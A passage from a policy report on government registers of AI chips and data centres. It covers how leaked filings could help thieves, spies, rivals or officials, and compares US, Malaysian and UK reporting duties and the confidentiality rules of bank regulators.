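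A thief needs the address, the status of the chips and a recent date. A quarterly report has limited use because the company files it two weeks after the count and may have installed the chips by then. Event reports and shipping notices are more dangerous because they are more recent. A smuggler could use the same information legally at first by offering to buy idle chips from their owner.

Thieves who want model weights care more about who the tenants are. Heim compared stealing weights to stealing GPUs, because whoever has the finished model no longer needs the computing power used to train it. If a report names an AI developer as the main user of a hall, a thief knows where to bribe a technician or get a job. Someone who breaks in over the network may not need the address. The tenant entry stays useful to thieves as long as the developer rents the hall, but each stolen model loses value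 as it takes less computing power to train an equally good one.

### Foreign intelligence services

Even without access to the chips, an intelligence service could use exact counts to work out how large a model each developer could train and how quickly. From several quarters of filings, it could also work out how fast the country's capacity is growing. These figures go out of date. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a year-old figure for the largest data centre would be less than a third of the current one.

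The service could also find out what the regulator does not know. Suppose it has helped to smuggle 5,000 chips into a warehouse in a third country. If the warehouse is missing from a stolen copy of the register, inspectors have probably not discovered it. Similarly, a Chinese company can check whether its subsidiary is listed as a restricted customer, and switch to renting through a new one only if it is. This advantage may last a year or more, until the regulator notices the breach.

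Much of this can be learned without spying. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a November 2026 analysis of Huawei's Horinger site, so outside researchers study Chinese data centres as well. For the largest sites, a foreign intelligence service with its own satellites can probably make estimates at least as good as those researchers' estimates, and a stolen report would mainly make them more exact.

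### Rivals, suppliers and investors

Planned capacity is probably the most commercially sensitive field. Suppose an AI developer has 50,000 H100s and tells the regulator in April that it will add 50,000 more to the same cluster by 1 September. At 40 percent of peak performance, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 59 days on the old cluster and 29 on the enlarged one. A rival who saw the plan would guess that the developer was waiting for the new chips and could finish a run of that size around the end of September. The rival could bring forward its own release, or try to hire the developer's engineers in August, just before the run would start. The guess could be wrong, because the developer might use the new chips to serve customers, or the building might be late.

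The company that sells the chips could do more with the same entry. At $30,000 each, the order is worth $1.5 billion. Buyers usually get a better price if the seller believes they can wait or buy elsewhere. If the report shows that the developer has not yet bought the chips and needs them by September, the seller can hold out for a higher price, and an extra 5 percent would cost the developer $75 million. The electricity supplier has a similar advantage. The new chips alone need 35 megawatts at their rated power, and a supplier that knows the site and the date also knows how little time the developer has to find an alternative.

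Once the developer has signed its contracts, neither supplier can use the information to raise the price. By September, satellite images may show the cooling units anyway.

Existing chip counts can also weaken a buyer's bargaining position, though less. A chip designer knows what it sold to a customer but not always what the customer bought from competitors. If it learns that 95 percent of a customer's chips are its own, it has less reason to believe the customer's threat to switch. An investor gains more from learning that a plan has changed than from learning the plan itself. If the 50,000 chips disappear from the July filing, a trader who sees the filing learns of a cancelled $1.5 billion order before the supplier's shareholders do.

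Companies publish some of these details themselves. Elon Musk has posted about the Colossus sites, and the developer Crusoe gave Abilene's power capacity and GPU count in its 2024 impact report, as Epoch AI notes. This weakens any claim that all capacity figures are trade secrets. But a company can wait to publish until it has signed its contracts, and it loses that choice if someone leaks its report.

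### Officials with access

Encryption doesn't protect the reports from an official who is allowed to read them and holds the key. The official could profit by trading on the cancelled order, or by selling a supplier the date by which a buyer needs its chips. Sastry and colleagues' warning about officials who move to a competing firm also applies here, because those officials would still remember a rival's plans.

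Political misuse would probably involve planned sites and tenants. An official could give the address of a future data centre to its local opponents before the company has announced it, or reveal a Chinese tenant shortly before a vote on export controls. A minister could also use the register to pick inspection targets among companies that had criticised the government. Most of this information loses its value once it is public, so officials would be most tempted to misuse it in the months before an announcement.

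### Why a full register is more sensitive than its entries

A reader who has every filing can combine ones that are of limited use alone. Suppose a landlord reports that a cloud company rents Hall 3 at a certain address. The cloud company reports 60,000 chips under a site number, with an AI developer as the main user, and the developer lists that site number in its plans for September. Together, these filings show which hall probably holds the developer's next model, and from what date.

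An attacker who stole a complete register would also be spared the work of searching for data centres. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for RAND, said that for US officials, checking data centres without knowing where they all were, or where their chips were, was "like finding a needle in a haystack". An attacker with the register could sort it for sites with many chips and a small power connection, or for the one building that several companies depend on. Intruders have already got into a US bank regulator's email and a US government system with data on chemical facilities, so a regulator cannot assume that its files are safe.

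The compilation reveals the least new information about the giant campuses, which Epoch AI already ranks, and the most about small sites and the connections between companies. Removing the company names would give little protection. For example, New Carlisle is the only site in the public ranking with a current capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, so a reader could recognize an anonymous entry of that size and learn the site's chip models, tenants and plans.

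## The US attempt to require reports under defence-production law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, instructed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make sure that American industry can supply the country's defence.

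Section 705 of the Act lets the president demand information, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Congress clarified in 2003 that this power includes collecting information for studies of whether US industry can support national defence. The president delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau has run compulsory industry surveys since the mid-1980s. The Federal Register (2015) sets out the rules for these surveys, 15 CFR part 702. Under these existing rules, a company has not complied if it gives only totals when the bureau has asked for details, and it cannot refuse to answer because it has promised its customers confidentiality.

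In the Federal Register in September 2024, the bureau argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most powerful models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies were building such models, or had the hardware to do so, to decide whether to stimulate development. Besides this argument about supply, the bureau gave safety reasons, which concerned the models rather than the hardware.

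### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, without waiting for a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models. Its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls this survey a pilot.

Little of the survey's content is public, but a trade association's later complaints give some idea of the questions. In *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association asked the bureau to revise the survey's list of performance benchmarks and its questions about tests for dangerous capabilities, and to allow more room for explanation on pauses in development and the role of outside evaluators. These topics all concern models. The bureau stated that the survey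 collected information responsive to the order's reporting duties, which included clusters. But it had chosen the recipients because they developed models, so a company that only owned a large cluster and rented it out may never have received the survey.

### The proposed rule, step by step

The September 2024 proposal would have turned the one-off survey into a standing duty for companies to report without being asked. Under the existing regulations, nobody had to respond until the bureau issued a survey, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024).

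The proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States, as well as universities and research centres. It included the foreign branches of US companies but did not mention foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies under local law. A US cloud company with a cluster in Johor would have had to report the cluster if a branch held the chips, but could have argued that it had nothing to report if a Malaysian subsidiary held them.

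Companies had to file a notice for training a model with more than 10^26 operations or for "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster above 10^20 operations per second. They also had to report any such activity planned for the following six months.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company emails a notice of current and planned activities | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
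| The bureau sends questions | None |
| The company answers | 30 calendar days after receiving them |
| The company corrects an incomplete notice or answer | 14 calendar days after the bureau points this out, repeated if necessary |
| The company clarifies an answer | 7 calendar days, with extensions on request |
| A company with nothing new confirms this | Each quarter, for seven quarters after its last notice |

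Suppose a company gives notice of a planned cluster on 15 April and the bureau sends its questions a week later. The answers are due on 22 May. If the bureau finds them incomplete on 29 May, the company must correct them by 12 June, about two months after the notice. This is fast enough for a cluster that opens in September. But suppose the company decides on 20 April to buy an existing cluster and takes it over on 1 May. It does not have to give notice until 15 July, and the answers may not arrive until late August.

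The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) supported quarterly notices but proposed that companies also report important unplanned developments promptly, for example within one business week. It warned that a developer might otherwise start a risky training run right after filing.

The wording also left ongoing reporting unclear. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) asked whether a company had to keep reporting the same cluster after the first report. The bureau's explanation suggested that it did, at least by confirming each quarter that nothing had changed. Read literally, however, the rule covered acquiring a cluster but not keeping or selling one. An owner could have reported its cluster once, confirmed for seven quarters that it had acquired nothing new, and then stopped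 filing while the cluster was still running. If it sold the chips to a foreign company outside the United States, it was not clear that either company would have had to tell the bureau. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) proposed fixing part of this problem by having the owner confirm, after the first report, that the cluster was still in operation. MIRI also wanted companies to report hardware sales and name the buyers.

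### Two changes to the definition of a cluster

*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a comment for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, quotes the order's original definition. The machines had to be in a single data centre, with network connections of over 100 Gbit/s and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The bureau kept the capacity figure but raised the network speed to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the single-data-centre condition, without explaining either change.

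The proposal's higher speed threshold would have exempted some clusters. A company with 110,000 H100s in one building, connected at 200 Gbit/s, had to report under the order's definition but would not have had to under the proposal. Dropping the single-building condition would have added linked sites that were each too small to count alone. This was probably the more important change, because developers are learning to spread training across sites. Chaudhry recommended the order's definition for a national chip registry, although that definition would have left out these linked sites.

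### Questions about clusters and about models

The order asked for three facts about a cluster: that it existed, where it was and how powerful it was. The text of the proposed rule did not list the last two. A company's notice had to identify the activity, and the details would follow in its answers to the bureau's questions. The rule named four topics for those questions:

- the training of powerful models and the security of that training
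- who owns and holds the model weights, and how they protect them
- the results of safety tests
- other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

Since the list of topics was not exhaustive, the bureau could have added questions about a cluster's address and chips. It presumably would have, because its explanation of the proposal repeated the order's requirement to report clusters. But a cloud company that trained no models could not have learned from the rule what it would need to report. MIRI recommended adding a fifth topic covering the "location, capabilities, usage, and security" of clusters.

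MIRI's detailed list went well beyond the order's three facts. It included the number of chips of each type, expansion plans with dates, electricity contracts, major customers, the split between training and inference, and where staff could shut down a cluster from. These answers could help an official judge whether an operator was ready for an emergency, but many would also be useful to a saboteur, and MIRI itself warned that a leak would be a serious security problem for the data centres. The proposal is stronger if the bureau collects only the basic inventory from everyone and has inspectors review emergency plans and shutdown points on site.

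Chaudhry instead called for a registry that would include individual GPUs, with chip makers separately reporting large sales so that officials could compare the two sets of figures. The US proposal included neither this comparison nor a programme of site visits, although the Act allows inspections of premises.

The trade associations wanted less data and fewer reports. The bureau had estimated that reporting would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. SIIA, CCIA and the Chamber each divided this by 15, the highest number of companies the bureau expected, and considered the result, about 333 hours per company, far too low. That is the lowest average the estimate allows, since with five companies it would be 1,000 hours each. The Chamber and CCIA still made a reasonable point about the complexity of the work. The Chamber listed the staff who would have to contribute, including infrastructure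 managers, model testers, lawyers and the people who forecast customers' demand for computing power.

Much of that work concerned models, although predicting six months of customer demand is also a burden for a hardware report. All three associations argued in some form for annual or half-yearly reporting, but their case is therefore weaker for a plain hardware inventory than for a report on safety tests. CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions, though 30 days seems enough for an inventory.

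### What "confidential" meant

The bureau promised to treat everything companies submitted under the new rule as confidential under section 705(d) of the Act. The existing regulation, 15 CFR 702.3, implements that protection. It makes all responses to the bureau's surveys confidential, and nobody may publish or disclose them unless the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads the bureau, decides that withholding them is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The president originally held this power and delegated it. The regulation does not require the Under Secretary to warn the company or hear its objections first.

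Anyone who wilfully breaks the ban on disclosure faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine is about a third of the price Heim gave for a single data-centre GPU, so it would hardly deter an official selling a company's plans to a competitor, though the prison term might. An official who exposed the reports through carelessness would not have committed this crime. Because the ban covers disclosure but not use, an official who traded shares on a company's plans without telling anyone might not have broken it, although other laws could apply.

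The confidentiality promise had a technical weakness. Section 702.3 protects responses to a survey, which the regulation defines as a questionnaire or other request for information. A company's answers to the bureau's questions clearly qualify, but its quarterly notice might not, because the company would send it before receiving any questions. The proposed text did not extend the protection to notices, and only the accompanying explanation promised to cover everything. According to the 2015 notice in the Federal Register, the Act also prohibits disclosure if the company asks for confidential treatment, which is a partial safeguard. A company could have added that request to every email, but one more sentence in the rule could have explicitly protected the notices.

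The bureau's definition distinguishes "confidential" from the "Confidential" level of classified information. The label made it illegal to disclose a cluster's address, but it did not automatically impose the security clearances and storage rules that apply to classified documents.

### Email, storage and access

The bureau acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked the public how to collect and store it. The proposed rule gave an email address for the notices but left the method for submitting answers to later instructions. It did not specify where the bureau would keep the reports, which officials could read them, when it would delete them or whether it would tell companies about a breach.

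Access by other agencies was particularly unclear. The bureau conducts its industry studies at the request of other parts of the government, including the Defense Department and NASA. The regulation does not define "disclose", so a company could not tell whether the bureau might pass a data centre's address to another agency without the Under Secretary's approval.

SIIA made the most specific objection to email. People often send an encrypted attachment in one message and its password in another. If both go to the same inbox, an intruder who gets in can open the file. SIIA suggested a web portal, possibly modelled on the one the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses for software suppliers' security declarations. It also recommended an isolated storage system with access controls and technical limits on copying data out. These measures address the inbox's weakness, but a portal also needs protection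 because everyone's reports pass through it.

CCIA wanted the bureau to write its security procedures into the rule and choose a safer way to submit reports than email. Publishing the main requirements would let companies judge the system before they had to use it, while technical details that might help an intruder could stay private. SIIA and CCIA asked the bureau to collect only what it needed and to clarify whether reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The Chamber asked for such an exemption. None of the three industry groups asked for a deletion date or a duty to report breaches, two of the bureau's main omissions.

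MIRI argued that the bureau should respond to the data's sensitivity by protecting it well rather than collecting too little. It proposed three levels of confidentiality. The highest would cover secret training methods and probably the locations of model weights and cybersecurity details. The middle level would allow sharing with selected agencies or trusted partners, and the lowest would cover information that could do little harm if leaked. MIRI did not assign cluster addresses to a level. The address of a huge campus might belong in the lowest level, but not if the same entry named the developer whose model was there. The bureau would therefore have had to classify combinations of facts as well as individual fields.

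### After the revocation

The comment period on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The quarterly reporting duty had not become law by July 2026. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the Code of Federal Regulations, but the government's online edition, eCFR, still ended part 702 at section 702.6.

The older survey rules stayed in force after the order was revoked. A Bureau of Industry and Security page available in July 2026 cites section 705 and part 702 as the bureau's authority to require answers to another industry survey. The confidentiality rule on that page has no expiry date, so the revocation alone would not have allowed officials to publish the answers from January 2024. The bureau could use the same powers for a new survey of cluster owners if it tied the survey to national defence, although Congress has to renew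 much of the Defense Production Act periodically.

A survey would be less useful than the proposed rule for finding unknown clusters, because the bureau has to know whom to ask. The bureau may also exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year. A developer that set up a new company to hold its next cluster could request that exemption, even if the cluster was larger than any the bureau knew about.

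## Reports required by export-control and data-centre law

The quarterly reports on US clusters never became compulsory, but since 19 November 2026 a Commerce Department regulation, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", has required companies to report some of the AI chips they send abroad. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The text uses "SI" (Super Intelligence) in place of "AI" because, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains, an executive order changed the term.

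The rule requires licences for certain exports but waives that requirement in two cases if the supplier files a report. One waiver is for chips going to US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The other is for data centres that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese or other restricted companies, but only to run recommendation systems. A supplier that has a licence, or never needed one, files neither report, so the rule does not create an inventory.

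### The monthly shipment report

The exporter files the monthly report, or the company that re-exports the chips or transfers them within the country. It is due by the first business day of the month after the transaction. According to the National Law Review (2026), it must identify:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parent companies
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
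- the export-control classification, down to the paragraph
- the product name and stock number
- the total processing performance (TPP)
- the quantity
- the date of the transaction

If a server maker ships 4,000 H100s to the Malaysian subsidiary of a US cloud company on 10 December 2026, its report is due on Monday 4 January 2027. The report for a shipment on Monday 30 November was due the next day. Including the stock number makes the report more useful than giving only total processing performance (TPP), because the number can show whether the chips are H100s or H200s.

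An exporter could probably comply without naming the data centre, because the list does not include a site address. "Ultimate destination" usually means a country in US export paperwork, though it could mean a building. The names of the parties may not reveal the site either, since the buyer's office may be in Kuala Lumpur and its chips in Johor.

Even an exact address could soon be out of date. US export rules define an in-country transfer as a change in who uses an item or what they use it for. If the cloud company moves its 4,000 chips from Johor to a hall near Kuala Lumpur and keeps using them in the same way, the move is not a transfer and nobody has to report it. The company would need a licence to sell them to a Malaysian company.

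The bureau learns more about licensed shipments, because applicants must give the names and addresses of the recipient and the end user. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register adds conditions for advanced chips sold to China under licence. The recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant must list remote users in China and certain other countries.

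Shipments to most of Europe need neither a licence nor a monthly report unless the supplier knows the data centre will serve restricted companies above the threshold. The system does not cover chips that stay in the United States, so Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana, the largest in Epoch AI's ranking, does not appear in these reports.

### The recommender-system report

The second report concerns customers rather than shipments. It replaces the licence a supplier would otherwise need once a restricted company's share of a data centre exceeds 12 million TPP. This exception to the licence requirement covers computing power for tools that, in the definition quoted by Holland & Knight, are "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. An online shop's product suggestions qualify, but a system that generates text, images or software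 does not.

The supplier files this report online. According to Katten, it includes the customer, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks the supplier made. Katten's list does not include a site address, but it may not be complete.

A Chinese retailer that rents 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt to rank its products would have access to about 31.6 million TPP. The supplier would report the retailer's name, that figure and the checks the supplier made. If the retailer then used the chips at night to train a model that writes product descriptions, it would lose the exception, but the report would stay the same because it mainly shows how many chips the customer has. To enforce the exception's condition on use, the bureau would need evidence of what the chips were running, which the supplier may not have either.

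The rule's text and its official explanation also seem to conflict. The text exempts operators that serve recommender systems if the supplier reports, but Katten point out that one passage of the explanation lets these operators continue for 90 days, after which they need a licence. Katten advise companies to confirm that the exception is available before they rely on it.

### Information that companies must collect but not file

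Companies will keep most of the information collected under the rule. A supplier must find out how the operator of a foreign data centre checks its customers, and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls any of those customers. If the operator cannot or will not say, the supplier is presumed to know about a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt.

The law firms' advice goes further. Katten recommends that operators track the computing power they allocate to each group of related customers across linked sites. An operator that follows this advice will have much of what a regulator would want in an inventory. The bureau doesn't receive this information automatically, but US export rules generally require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years and produce them on request. Heim and colleagues preferred that companies hold most customer data in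 this way and provide it when asked.

The rule also creates a confidentiality problem between companies. A data centre may have to tell its chip supplier about its customers, and the supplier may have an interest in a competing business. Nvidia, for example, has invested in the cloud company CoreWeave, so a rival cloud company that buys Nvidia chips would have good reason to withhold its customer list. The rule calls for "sufficient information" about the checks, so a description of the procedure and a signed statement about ownership might be enough. An independent auditor could inspect the full list and confirm the statement. Only their contract protects any information the data centre gives the supplier, because the confidentiality clause in export law covers information that the government holds.

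Data centres that already served restricted customers above the threshold must meet an earlier deadline, obtaining a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or risk restrictions on future exports. The bureau could learn more about existing Chinese rentals from their applications than from either of the new reports.

The bureau may not have the power to regulate all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. If a court rejected the remote-access controls, the recommender report would end too, since it exists only to waive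 their licence requirement. The monthly report would probably survive because it concerns physical shipments, which the bureau has long regulated.

The new rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the bureau never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required some approved companies to give 60 days' notice of data centres planned in countries they had not previously reported, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. The government would then have learned of a site before any chips arrived there, rather than afterwards through a monthly shipment report.

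### What export law keeps confidential

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 protects information that companies submit under US export controls. It covers licence applications and information obtained through "a recordkeeping or reporting requirement", so it applies to both new reports. The government must withhold this information from the public, even in response to freedom-of-information requests, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest.

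Like the bureau's survey rules, the export clause doesn't require the Secretary to warn the company first. But its scope is clearer, because a monthly export report is plainly a response to a reporting requirement.

People outside the bureau can still see exporters' reports. The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee responsible for export controls can request them, for example during a dispute over chip sales to China. The committee may not publish confidential material unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Agencies that enforce export controls also exchange information with one another, so investigators elsewhere in the government may read the reports.

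The clause is less clear about sharing information with foreign governments. It requires the Secretary to withhold information from "public disclosure", and a confidential transfer to another government is arguably not public. Malaysia has asked the US government for a list of Nvidia's buyers, and the US might be able to share names from its files without publishing them. A company could not tell from this clause when that would happen or what Malaysia could do with the names.

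The clause also does not specify how the bureau must store the reports. It sets no penalty of its own for a leak, but under the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees who disclose a company's secrets without authorisation face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal.

Companies that comment on the rule have much less protection. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes comments by default. To keep part of a comment confidential, a company must mark that part, justify the secrecy, cite a legal basis and supply a second version for publication. The name of the confidential file must begin with "BC", for business confidential, or the government will assume that the document is public. The bureau also encourages companies to scan a printed copy of the public version, because readers can sometimes recover blacked-out text from a digital file. A cloud company explaining how the 12 million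 TPP threshold affects its customers could easily reveal more in its comment than in a monthly report.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would let the Commerce Department track chips after they arrive. The Chip Security Act (S. 1705 in the Senate and H.R. 3447 in the House) dates from May 2025, and the two versions began with the same main provisions:

- Within 180 days, the department must require controlled chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location before anyone exports them.
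- A company with an export licence or other authorisation must promptly report credible information that a chip is somewhere other than the place in its application, has gone to a different user, or has been the target of tampering.
- The department may verify who owns exported chips and where they are, keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and require licence holders to supply the information for that record.

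The third provision, which would let Commerce keep a record, comes closest to an inventory. Under the November rule, a US cloud company can move its chips from Johor to Kuala Lumpur without telling anyone. Commerce could use the new power to require current addresses. But the bill says that the department "may" keep a record, so whether one exists would depend on the government of the day.

The November rule may have widened a gap in the diversion reports, which compare a chip's actual location with the one in the licence application. A US-headquartered company in Malaysia can now receive chips without a licence, so there may be no application to compare against. The monthly shipment report could be used instead, but only if it gives a more precise location than the country.

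The industry's main objection is to the location mechanism. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, opposed "blanket mandates" for untested and potentially infeasible chip features and warned that they could undermine trust in American technology. There is some evidence for this warning. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips and cited American proposals for tracking. But the objection is weak against the diversion reports or the record, which the department could base on documents and inspections.

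The confidentiality provision is weak by comparison. The 2025 text directs the Secretary to "prioritize confidentiality" when introducing further security mechanisms after the first round. It does not specify who may read the location record or how long the department may keep it. The confidentiality clause in the Export Control Reform Act would probably cover what licence holders submit about their exports. It is less clear whether that clause would also cover location data the department gets from the chips, because the Chip Security Act is a separate law. Adding a sentence that applies the existing clause to the whole record would settle this.

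According to press reports on 4 December 2026, the bill was set to be included in the annual defence bill. Both chambers must pass the defence bill and the president must sign it before any of these duties can take effect. Lawmakers often rewrite provisions when they add them to a larger bill, so the 2025 text is only a guide to what companies might have to report. For an inventory, the record of locations and users matters more than the on-chip mechanism, and Congress could keep either without the other.

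### Malaysia's plan

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone exporting or transhipping high-performance AI chips of US origin to obtain a permit and notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. Smugglers will not comply, and the government has no reliable count of imports that would show chips were missing.

The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has proposed a law that would require companies to disclose the operator, location and chip imports of each planned data centre. The government would also monitor the sites' electricity use.

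If the law applies only to new projects, it will miss the 55 data centres already running. If it also covers approved projects that are not yet running, it will reach another 62. Chips that companies imported before the law would still need a first count, and they may include the most suspicious cases.

The law also has to require each fact from the company that knows it. A landlord in Johor might lease a hall to a Singaporean company that owns 8,000 chips and rents them to three customers. If the landlord had to report the chips, it would have to guess or take the tenant's word. The landlord should instead report who the tenant is and how much electricity it uses, while the tenant, as the chip owner, should report the models, quantities and import dates. If Malaysia wanted to know about Chinese users, the chip owner would also have to name its direct customers, though they might be intermediaries.

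Even with the secure and confidential channel that the analyst Royce Tan called for, an operator could breach a confidentiality agreement with its tenant by reporting. The law would also have to override such agreements, as the US survey rules do. In exchange, it could limit what officials may do with the information.

The hardest limit to write is the one on sharing reports with the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule may face import restrictions, tighter chip controls or a lower standing in the US export system. Malaysia therefore has a strong reason to share its register with the US government. A Chinese tenant may worry more about a Malaysian official lawfully forwarding its name than about a hacker. If Malaysia promises confidentiality without mentioning foreign governments, tenants will probably assume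 that the United States can read their reports, and some will try to stay off the register.

Malaysia's Official Secrets Act could protect the files. Officials can classify documents under it, and someone who leaks them can go to prison for one to seven years, a harsher penalty than the American ones. But the Act protects the government's control over its documents and gives companies no say in which ministries or foreign partners receive them, so the new law would need its own rules on sharing.

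### Registration in the United Kingdom

Britain treats data centres as essential services that should keep working. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and the House of Commons debated its principles at second reading in January 2026. As introduced, the bill would extend existing network-security law to data centres with a rated IT load of at least one megawatt, or at least ten megawatts if they serve only their owner's business. The duties would start only after the bill becomes law and ministers bring the relevant parts into force.

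Operators above the threshold would have to notify the regulator that the law applies to them. They would also have to manage security risks and report serious incidents, giving a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. Malaysia has no comparable duty to report incidents.

The bill's thresholds are based on "rated IT load", the electrical capacity available to a site's computers, and it does not create a register of chips. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10.2 kilowatts, so a one-megawatt hall could run at most about 780 H100s, but it might contain none. The regulator would learn from the notification that a site was above the threshold, and could ask for more details when it needed them. Oddly, a developer with more than 6,000 H100s in a nine-megawatt data centre for its own models could stay outside the system, while a landlord with a two-megawatt building full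 of ordinary office servers would have to register.

To keep this information confidential, British officials would rely partly on the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for national security and commercial interests. Both exemptions require officials to weigh the public interest in disclosure, so a company would be less certain of confidentiality than under the US export clause. A register of addresses and power thresholds needs less protection than one that lists chips and tenants.

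### How the duties compare

| Duty | Who reports | What the government receives | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US monthly report, in force | Exporter, re-exporter or company making the transfer | Parties, parent companies, destination, chip models, quantities and dates, but apparently no site address | Export Control Reform Act; release if the Secretary finds it in the national interest |
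| US recommender report, in force | Supplier of the chips | Customer, aggregate TPP and checks made | The same |
| Chip Security Act, 2025 text | Holder of an export licence or other authorisation | Diversion and tampering; current location and end user if Commerce asks | General instruction on confidentiality; the export clause probably covers company reports |
| Malaysian plan | Companies planning data centres; others still unclear | Operator, location, chip imports and electricity use | No specific protection announced; the Official Secrets Act may apply |
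| UK bill, as introduced | Data-centre operator above the power threshold | That the operator is covered; serious incidents | Freedom-of-information exemptions, subject to the public interest |

The US export reports have the strongest written protection, but they give officials little information about where chips are after delivery. Malaysia wants both the number of chips and their location, the combination most useful to inspectors and thieves, and has not yet explained how it would keep this information secret. It could copy the American clause, but it would need to add a rule on foreign governments' access, because the United States would be more interested in a Malaysian register than anyone else.

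## How bank regulators protect companies' information

Malaysia would have to write confidentiality rules for a chip register from scratch, but bank supervisors have used such rules for decades. Their examiners read loan files, internal forecasts and network diagrams that a bank would not show a competitor. In the United States, three federal agencies do most of this work: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau that supervises national banks. The OCC's experience is the most useful for compute reporting because hackers reportedly had access to its email for well over a year while strict secrecy rules were in force.

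### What the law keeps secret

The law restricts disclosure of confidential supervisory information, which is information a bank regulator obtains or creates while supervising a bank. The Federal Reserve's definition, in eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information*, covers examination reports, letters between examiners and banks, and anything derived from them, such as a passage in a bank's board minutes that summarises an examiner's criticism.

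The definition leaves a bank free to use its own business papers. When a bank sends its business plan to the Federal Reserve, only the regulator's copy becomes confidential supervisory information. A chip register would need the same distinction. Without it, a cloud company that had reported 60,000 H100s might have to get the regulator's permission before telling a lender how many it owned.

Examination reports belong to the government even when the bank has a copy. Under the OCC's current rule, in eCFR, the agency's non-public information is "the property of the Comptroller". A bank with a business reason may show it to its directors, officers, employees, lawyers and auditors, and to consultants who have agreed in writing to keep it secret. It needs the OCC's approval to show almost anyone else, and it can't publish even a favourable report. If banks could publish favourable reports, depositors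 would soon take a bank's silence as a sign of trouble. The same reasoning applies to an inspector's findings about a data centre, such as a note that 500 chips are missing, but not to the company's own count.

The Federal Reserve may share confidential information about banks with other US bank supervisors for legitimate supervisory purposes. Most other agencies, including the police, must write to its General Counsel, stating what they want, how they will use it and why they cannot get it elsewhere. They must also promise not to pass it on without permission. The US industry-survey rules have no comparable procedure, so cluster owners could not tell which other agencies might see their reports.

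The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government records, but Exemption 8 allows agencies to withhold records contained in, or related to, examination, operating or condition reports on financial institutions. In a proposal to revise its disclosure rules, the OCC (2026) notes that courts have found the exemption is meant to prevent bank runs and to assure banks that they can safely cooperate with examiners. One court held in 2014 that the exemption covers any document "logically connected" to such a report. Officials therefore do not have to prove that each figure is a trade secret. But the exemption applies only to financial institutions, so a compute register would need its own confidentiality clause, like the one in US export law.

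In lawsuits, the agencies rely on the bank examination privilege. If an investor sues a bank and demands its examination report, the bank must notify the OCC and may not release the report on its own. Only the OCC can waive the privilege, although a federal court can order disclosure after giving the agency a chance to object. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington held, in *In re Subpoena Served upon the Comptroller of the Currency*, that the privilege protects the regulator's opinions and the bank's responses to them, but not purely factual material. A chip inventory is almost entirely factual, so if Congress copied this privilege for compute reports, a rival's lawyers might still be able to obtain the addresses and chip counts, though not an inspector's opinions.

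### Weak penalties and looser rules

The criminal penalties for leaking supervisory information are uncertain. The OCC warns in its current rule that anyone who discloses or misuses its information may be punished under the law against stealing government property, which allows up to ten years in prison if the property is worth more than $1,000. In August 2026 the OCC proposed deleting that warning, partly because courts have cast doubt on it. In *United States v. Blaszczak*, prosecutors charged hedge-fund traders who learned early of a Medicare agency's payment decisions. The Justice Department conceded that confidential government information typically counts as property only if it has economic value to the government itself, and an appeals court agreed with the defendants on this point in 2022.

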